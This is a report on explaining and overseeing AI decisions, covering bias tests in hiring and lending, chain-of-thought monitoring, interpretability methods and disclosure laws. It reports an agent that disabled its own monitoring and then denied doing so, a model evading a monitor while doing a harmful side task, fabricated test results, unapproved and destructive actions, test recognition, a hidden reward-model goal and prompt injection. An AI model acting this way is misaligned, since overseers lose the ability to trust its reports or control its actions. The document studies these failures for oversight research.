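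### Whether asking for reasons reduces bias

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether requiring a model to give reasons makes it decide more carefully, even if the reasons are incomplete. They tested 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore, all without names, and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnicities and with men or women. Some prompts asked only for a verdict or score, while others asked for an explanation of two or three sentences first.

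In one test, models compared each version with a plain résumé that lacked these details. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest win rates averaged 6.5 percentage points without explanations and 7.2 with them. In another test, models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers counted how often each group received the top score for a job. The gap in these rates averaged 6.3 points without explanations and 7.2 with them.

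Some models became fairer when they had to explain their decisions, others became less fair, and the researchers found no statistically significant tendency in either direction. These results are good evidence that short explanations don't reliably reduce bias, but weak evidence that they increase it.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on 120 real résumés, varying the candidate's name or pronouns. Asking for a reason didn't consistently reduce the differences between genders, and it had the unwanted side effect of making the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire a candidate, depending on the rest of the prompt.

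The bias measure uses statistical significance rather than the size of the gap, so it can't show how much fairer or less fair the decisions became. The drop in hiring is easier to interpret. Asking for reasons can change who gets an interview, so an employer who adds such a request should test the system again.

Longer reasoning may reduce bias more than a short rationale does. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of 3 to 5 points and note that Karvonen and Marks found larger ones, of 6 to 12 points, on the same résumés. They also note that the earlier study found less bias when models reasoned first. The two studies used different methods, though, which could account for some of the difference.

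Removing information from a job application can reduce bias more than telling the model to ignore it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, score Japanese résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. The models gave women slightly higher scores. Telling them to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the advantage. In the Singapore study, however, the models treated the groups differently even though the résumés had no names. An employer would have to remove other clues too, and some of them, such as languages, may be real qualifications.

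### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Written reasoning is more promising as a way to catch an agent that is planning something harmful. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads an agent's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that the company can block the action or ask a person to review it. Korbak and colleagues report that the reasoning of misbehaving models often contains plain statements of intent, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". In the second case, the website contained an instruction planted to mislead the agent, and a record of the payment alone might look like ordinary business.

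Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in its written reasoning. Some tasks are too hard to complete without writing down intermediate steps. On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to. The first reason is a better basis for oversight, because a tendency can change when developers train the next model.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested the argument from difficulty in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished reasoning text that a model needs for its computation from text that only rationalises an answer. When a task was hard enough to require the text, models struggled to complete it without revealing what they were doing, and needed substantial help to succeed.

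This result is consistent with the findings on bias. An agent committing an elaborate fraud has to keep track of many steps. To favour an applicant because of her religion, a model only has to interpret one sentence slightly more positively, so nothing forces it to write the reason down. A company that monitors its agents' reasoning for sabotage can't assume the same monitor will catch discrimination.

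The argument has limits for agents too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, even on a hard task. Some dangerous actions also take little reasoning, since an agent with access to a customer database could delete it with one command. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring alongside other safeguards, and warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought isn't strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without one.

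### What agents report about their own actions

When an agent finishes a task, it usually tells the user what it did. This account is separate from the chain of thought, and it can be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI discovered in October 2026. While moving a program to a new version, an agent removed a component that monitored the agent's behaviour, then told the user it had not done so.

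According to ABC News, the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguard but took a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. It suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence in trying to finish the task, but the user would have been misled whatever the cause.

Reasoning text can show that an agent weighed a safeguard against an instruction, which a list of its actions would not. But somebody had to compare the denial with what had happened to the program to discover that it was false. Zhang also found false reports in real coding sessions, so companies can expect some in ordinary work. They could check each report against a log that the agent can't edit, at least when the task involves payments, deletions or security settings.

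### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

Monitoring depends on models continuing to write reasoning that people can understand. Korbak and colleagues warn that several common development choices could end this. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning may drift away from ordinary English. If they reward the reasoning for looking good, it may become a less accurate account of how the model decides. New kinds of model could also do more of their reasoning in internal numbers and write less of it down.

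Publishing every chain of thought could make the reasoning less reliable. Users could report problems they found, but providers would have a strong incentive to train models to write reasoning that looks safe and avoids legal trouble. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against publication.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. That was reassuring because such models should also have limited ability to keep things out of their written reasoning.

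OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is less optimistic. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls both of its measures imperfect. These are how well models can control their reasoning text and how well they perform without writing any. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and some design changes improve this ability too. Training by reward, and training on text from other models, can increase models' control over their reasoning text.

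Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor and their reasoning more faithful. It is unclear whether the improvement would survive further training. The paper also identifies three ways monitoring can fail: the text may omit the relevant information, the text may express it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. A better monitor could fix the third problem but could not recover information missing from the text.

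Providers could at least measure changes in how easily a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes inexpensive scores for the reasoning's legibility and coverage, which any capable language model can produce. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such results when they release a model and to consider them when deciding whether to deploy it. A company could then see whether a new version of its agent is harder to oversee, even if it does the work better.

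*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes the several kinds of monitoring OpenAI uses for its internal agents. Activation probes first look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes internally. An AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation come next, and people respond to what these find. A company that rents its model usually can't run such probes itself, so it depends on the provider to run them.

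## Inspecting a model's internal computation

OpenAI runs activation probes on its own agents, one of several methods for studying the numbers inside a language model instead of the text it writes. Such methods might reveal a bias or a plan that the written reasoning leaves out, and companies may soon need them more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making an AI monitor suspicious. It succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. It did about as well with reasoning turned off, and even at the highest setting it wrote so little reasoning that the monitor had almost none to read.

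### From numbers to concepts

At each layer, a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely means much, but many concepts correspond to a direction, which is a second list with one number for each activation. To measure how strongly a concept is present, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. If a layer had only two activations, 5 and 2, and the direction for "female" was (0.6, 0.8), the measurement would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6.

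A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a direction in a model's activations from labelled examples. An engineer might run 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest payment requests through a language model, record the activations, and fit the probe to separate the two groups. The probe can then score new requests with little extra compute, because the language model computes the activations anyway.

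A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a large stock:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the same for every text, but the strengths f₁ to fₙ change from token to token. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. Researchers label each direction, for example as "debt" or "French", after looking at the texts in which it is strong. They call these directions features, but in feature attribution the word refers to a model's inputs.

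Circuit tracing links features across layers to show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The answer changed to "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with those for California.

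Interventions like this are important because a probe shows only that a model contains some information, not that the information affects its decisions. A model has to represent an applicant's gender to write "she" correctly, so finding gender in its activations is not evidence of discrimination unless changing that part of the activations also changes who gets a loan.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

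The Anthropic researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total roughly and the other to work out the last digit exactly. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training.

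The model's explanation does not describe how it added the numbers, but a reader would have no reason to doubt it, because the schoolbook method is a correct way to add them. A model that refuses a loan could likewise give the reasons a human loan officer would give, even if it reached the decision another way, because people have written a great deal about why banks refuse loans.

The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example isn't direct evidence about reasoning written before an answer. The researchers also examined that kind of reasoning, with mixed results. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they hinted at an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to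 produce steps that led there. The backwards reasoning is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the missing calculation, because circuit tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation and could have missed the calculation.

### Bias that appears with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used internal methods to make hiring decisions fairer. They first tested outcomes by giving 111 real résumés from the information technology sector names that suggested different races and genders, then asking language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

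With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

These details produced differences of up to 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 with individual instructions. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the employer was Meta. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture mentions diversity, but removing those phrases hardly changed the bias in the three commercial models where this was tested.

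The bias was also hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta and asked for only a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer eliminated the measurable bias, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding a sentence to it.

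The models' written reasoning did not reveal their bias. In conditions with a clear bias, Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, using its trained reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no acknowledgement of either in the reasoning. These are unverbalised biases, like those Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions.

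### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing the activations of four models with publicly available weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They found the directions for race and gender using short, computer-generated scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, rather than the résumés. For each direction, they edited the activations at every layer.

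1. They averaged the activations h(x) over texts about each group, such as men and women:

   r₊ = average of h(x) for one group

   r₋ = average of h(x) for the other group

2. They took the difference between the averages and scaled it:

   d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

   u = d / |d|

σ is the standard deviation of each activation. Dividing by it keeps activations that always vary widely from dominating the result, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero. Dividing d by its length, |d|, gives a direction u of length 1.

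3. They measured both averages along this direction and found the midpoint:

   b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

   The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, as in the earlier measurement.

4. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activations v to the midpoint:

   v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

They subtracted this shift for both race and gender, at every token.

Suppose again that a layer has two activations. They average (4, 5) for texts about women and (1, 1) for texts about men, and both standard deviations are 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8) if we ignore the 0.0001. Along this direction, the average is 6.4 for texts about women and 1.4 for texts about men, so the midpoint is 3.9. A token with activations (5, 2) measures 4.6, which is 0.7 above the midpoint. Subtracting 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) changes its activations to (4.58, 1.44), which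 measure 3.9. Every other token would also measure 3.9 after the edit, whatever the candidate's name.

The edit reduced the bias to usually less than 1 percentage point, and always less than 2.5. To check whether the edit also damaged the models, the researchers tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
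|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The midpoint edit had a negligible effect on two models' scores but substantially lowered Gemma-3 12B's, by 3.7 points. A cruder edit, which set the measurement to zero instead of the midpoint, stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers. In settings where the models had not been biased, the midpoint edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

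### Clues that remain when names are gone

Details other than names can indicate a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges.

The internal edit also greatly reduced this preference, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction for race. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges, because an edit based on race would be unlikely to remove a preference for something else, such as a college's reputation. The edit's main advantage over anonymising résumés is that it can reduce this bias without deleting every candidate's education, which an employer may not want to do.

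The edit removes the direct effect of race and gender on a decision, but proxies such as career breaks could still make interview rates unequal. The researchers tested only two racial groups and two genders, so biases about age or disability could remain. Most of their prompts also lacked the detailed job description a real employer would provide.

Unlike a chart for a loan officer, the edit works without anyone having to understand an explanation or overrule the model. It doesn't replace outcome tests, which the researchers needed to discover the bias and to confirm that the edit had reduced it.

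### Searching for a hidden goal

Karvonen and Marks knew which biases they were looking for. Finding a fault that nobody has described to the investigators is a harder test of inspection. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to satisfy the biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, Claude would add chocolate whether or not it suited the dish. According to Anthropic, the model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found internal features related to it.

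*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a contest in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden goal. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the goal.

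The result is good evidence that deeper access helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. The team that failed also lacked the training data, which contained documents describing the reward models' biases. A fault that arises by accident might not be described in the training data, and would then be harder to find even with full access. One failure is also too few to show that teams without deeper access would usually fail.

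### Inspecting models before release

Anthropic has made internal inspection part of its safety checks. In February 2026, it tried several inspection methods, including sparse autoencoders, while assessing Claude Opus 4.6. In June, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal computation indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while taking them.

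That finding could affect how a company responds to such an incident. If an agent deleted a shared file because it misunderstood its instructions, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. If the agent already represented the deletion as forbidden, they would probably help less, and the company would be wiser to restrict what the agent can delete.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which converts the activations at one token into a description in ordinary language. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged and compared these descriptions with what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic lists several differences between the model's internal state and its words:

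- It left a caveat out of its answer although it represented the caveat as important.
- It took a significant action that the user had not requested, while representing the user as having approved it.
- It reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action after it had apparently already decided to.

In another case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game, with two versions of its strategy. It reported that one version had won decisively in test runs, but it could not run code. In the description of its activations, the passage appeared as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

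A careful user could have caught this false report without inspecting the model's internals, by noticing that the model had no tools for running code. The activations add information about why the report was false, and suggest that it was not an honest mistake.

Anthropic concluded that the findings resembled those for earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. However, the investigator examined transcripts that already looked suspicious, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. The activations came from an early version of the model, which may differ from the one Anthropic released. A trained system generated the descriptions, which can be wrong, and an investigator built on Claude might overlook the same things as the model it investigates.

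### When a model recognises a test

The same method suggested that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes treated a conversation as a test without mentioning this in its output. In one simulated scenario, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept encouraging contact with friends, family and a therapist. But the descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise, although nothing in the text mentioned grading.

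Such recognition appears to be increasing. Anthropic now scores each transcript in its automated audit on how strongly the internal evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to indicate a connection, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

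A link between recognising a test and making a choice doesn't mean that recognition made the model behave better. The model might have behaved the same way without it, or recognition might have made it behave worse by leading it to decide that nothing was at stake. In some of the flagged transcripts for Mythos 5.1, the model complied with a harmful request or took an unauthorised action after representing the situation as fake. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect for Mythos 5.2, as cheema objects. Without one, a company can't tell how well the audit predicts what the model will do in real use. Researchers could investigate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and running the same tests again, much as they replaced Texas with California.

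### Incomplete coverage and misleading labels

Methods for inspecting a model's internal computation still miss most of it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that circuit tracing captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that the tools might have created some of what researchers saw. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours, and a loan file can run to thousands of words. A lender that found no sign of bias in a few traced decisions would therefore have little evidence that its model was fair.

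Sparse autoencoders can also divide activations into the wrong pieces. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from chosen features. Three of the four leading designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Artificial data may be easier or harder than real activations, but the result means that a good reconstruction doesn't prove a good explanation. Rudin similarly warned that a second model can match the original model's predictions for the wrong reasons.

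A feature's label can also mislead. Researchers usually choose it by looking at texts in which the feature is strongly active, and it may not fit when the feature is only weakly active. A broad feature can also stay inactive in some cases it should cover because a narrower feature is active instead. For instance, a feature labelled "woman" might stay inactive for graduates of women's colleges because those colleges have a separate feature. An auditor who switched off the "woman" feature and saw no change in approvals could wrongly conclude that the model did not use gender.

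### A contest with simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (texts designed to get past a model's safeguards). They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking the chatbot to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

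An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even with the new jailbreaks. The detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse:

- A detector that used a single feature couldn't even learn the training examples.
- A detector that used about 20 features learned them, but was distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

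A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Partly because of these results, the team reduced its research on sparse autoencoders.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler methods at probing, even in difficult conditions, where the researchers had hoped for an advantage.

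The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. Harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, such as in whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have relied on formatting instead of on what the user wanted. LIME exposed a similar fault in the classifier of posts about religion. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods revealed such accidental patterns about as well.

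These comparisons give companies a strong reason to use a probe for faults they can already describe, such as harmful requests or attempted fraud. They are weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought of, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. Smith and colleagues still expect sparse autoencoders to help researchers investigate mysterious failures. The comparisons don't apply to Karvonen and Marks's method, which uses group averages rather than a sparse autoencoder.

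Natural language autoencoders, a newer approach to the same problem, can describe an internal state that nobody has labelled, such as the model's apparent belief that a user had approved an action. But people may find a fluent description more convincing than a list of numbers, so researchers need to check it by changing the activations or testing the model's behaviour.

### Downloaded and rented models

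A deployer's options depend largely on whether it has the model's weights. A company that downloads them can record activations on its own cases, train probes, and edit directions while the model runs. It can also keep using the same version for as long as it likes, so its findings stay relevant.

Some of the tools are free, including Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders for its downloadable Gemma 2 models. It covers every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. Google DeepMind released it because training a full set costs too much for most people outside industry. A probe or an edit based on group averages costs far less, but a company still needs computers that can run the model and engineers who understand these methods. If the company replaces the model, it has to find the directions again.

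A company that rents a model through an interface usually has no access to its activations, so it can't apply the edit that worked for Mistral and Gemma. Karvonen and Marks had the same problem with GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. They found the bias in all three but couldn't try the edit on them.

The company can still run paired tests with its own prompts, remove names, and change its instructions, although this study found that instructions against bias were unreliable. To inspect the model's internal computation, it depends on the provider or on outside assessors to whom the provider gives access. The tests they report may be quite unlike the company's own work. The hiring bias appeared only when the prompt included realistic details, which a provider's general tests might leave out.

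A downloadable model might make more mistakes on the company's own cases, so access to its weights is not enough reason to choose it. The company could compare the two models after applying the remedies each allows, such as anonymised applications for the rented model and edited activations for the downloaded one. If the rented model passed the paired tests and was more accurate, the lack of access to its weights would matter little for this bias. If it failed them, the company could change its prompts, ask the provider for a fix or use another model, but it could not repair the rented model's fault on its own.

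## Whether duties to disclose and explain change what companies do

Even when an explanation reveals a fault, the company must choose to fix it or be forced to. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have created duties to disclose and explain, hoping that applicants, customers, regulators and courts will act on what companies reveal.

### What a lender has to tell a refused borrower

Suppose the lender uses its points table and approves anyone who scores at least 320. A woman with one year in her job and no missed payments scores 305, so the lender refuses her. What it has to tell her depends on where she lives.

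In the United States, federal law requires a lender that denies credit to give the applicant its principal reasons. They must be specific and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned that a lender breaks the law if it picks the closest reason from a standard checklist and that isn't the real reason, the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported. In May 2026, the bureau repeated that the duty covers machine-learning models, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*.

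EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them entirely by computer. The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), began when a mobile operator relied on an automated credit check to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, gave her only a limited explanation and invoked trade secrecy, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*.

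The Court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so a complex formula wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this review as closed proceedings.

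Under an earlier EU ruling, a company that only produces a score can also owe this explanation if the lender "draws strongly" on the score (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). US credit law directly binds the lender but not the vendor of the score.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's credit. Under Article 13, the provider has to give the deployer, in this case the lender, instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits, but the borrower doesn't receive them. Under Article 86, the borrower could ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

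The AI Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed most of the high-risk rules. For stand-alone systems that assess credit or job applicants, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay affects most duties in Chapter III, which contains Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter but covers only systems that Chapter III classifies as high-risk, so it is unclear whether a borrower could use it before December 2027.

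Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower one that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

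Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the lender, within 30 days of a refusal, to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The lender must also tell the borrower how to request details such as the software's name and the kinds of data it used, how to correct wrong data, and how to ask for human review. It has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The Colorado law doesn't expressly require companies to give applicants reasons for a refusal. But the employee who reviews a refusal must be able to learn the principal factors behind the score, so a lender's staff may know more about the refusal than the applicant does. US credit law gives borrowers a right to reasons, but job applicants usually have no equivalent federal right.

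The table shows what the lender might say to the woman with 305 points under each duty.

| Duty | What the lender might tell her | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notice | The main reason was her length of employment | Her score, the cut-off and why employment matters |
| EU data protection law | One year in her job earned 5 points, and four years would have been enough | The full formula |
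| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A scoring system led to the refusal, mainly because of her short time in the job | How the system calculates scores |
| Colorado's new law | An automated score led to the refusal, and she can correct her data or ask for a review | Why her score was low |

The EU data protection answer is the most useful to her, because she can check it and plan around it. But no answer in the table would show her that career breaks lead the points system to approve fewer women than men. She would need the results for everyone who applied to see that.

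### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software without a bias audit and notices to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. Each year, an independent auditor has to use parity ratios to compare how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer has to post a summary online. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software. The law's supporters expected job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to buy fairer ones.

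Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 notices.

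These low numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work test 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the interview 40%, and the score and the test 30% each, so the law doesn't apply, although a biased score could still keep many people from getting a job.

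Each employer decides which description fits its own process, and outsiders can't see the weights. An employer that publishes nothing may not use such tools, may believe that the law doesn't cover them, or may be hiding a bad audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether the employer is following the law or evading it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

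Only 9 of the 386 parity ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hid bad results, but selective publication would explain this pattern better than a market in which nearly every tool is fair.

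Audits also omitted a fifth of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, because the groups were too small. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Two audits with the same ratio may therefore not be equally thorough.

### What the city's enforcers missed

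A regulator could find out which employers are evading the duty to publish and which don't have one. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 in the same audits.

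The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. But better complaint handling would help only if applicants suspected a breach, which is difficult when they can't tell whether the law covers an employer's tool.

There is no causal evidence that Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues say missing information makes it impossible to know whether the law has done so, or has instead increased discrimination or made it harder to monitor. The Comptroller examined enforcement, not hiring decisions. One employer reported that it responded to the law by not using its hiring software for jobs in New York. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and no law requires the employer to audit them.

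California's rules on automated decisions also depend partly on how a company describes its process. From 1 January 2027, they will apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside them, a company needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company that really meets this test will have changed how it makes decisions. But reviewers often accept wrong recommendations even when they have explanations, so a qualified reviewer doesn't guarantee better decisions.

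### What model providers publish

Researchers as well as lawmakers press companies that build general-purpose models to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, such as the sources of their training data and the results of risk tests. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

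Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers made several criteria stricter in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, by an average of 15.5 points. Some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

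The rise in 2024 needs similar caution. That year, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on public information, and every company they had scored before released something new. This suggests that a direct request, with a public score attached, can get providers to disclose more. It doesn't show that they built better models, because the index measures what companies publish, not how their systems behave.

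Scores differed widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because corporate buyers ask for this information before they sign a contract. But buyers can't rely on every published figure. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a high test score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

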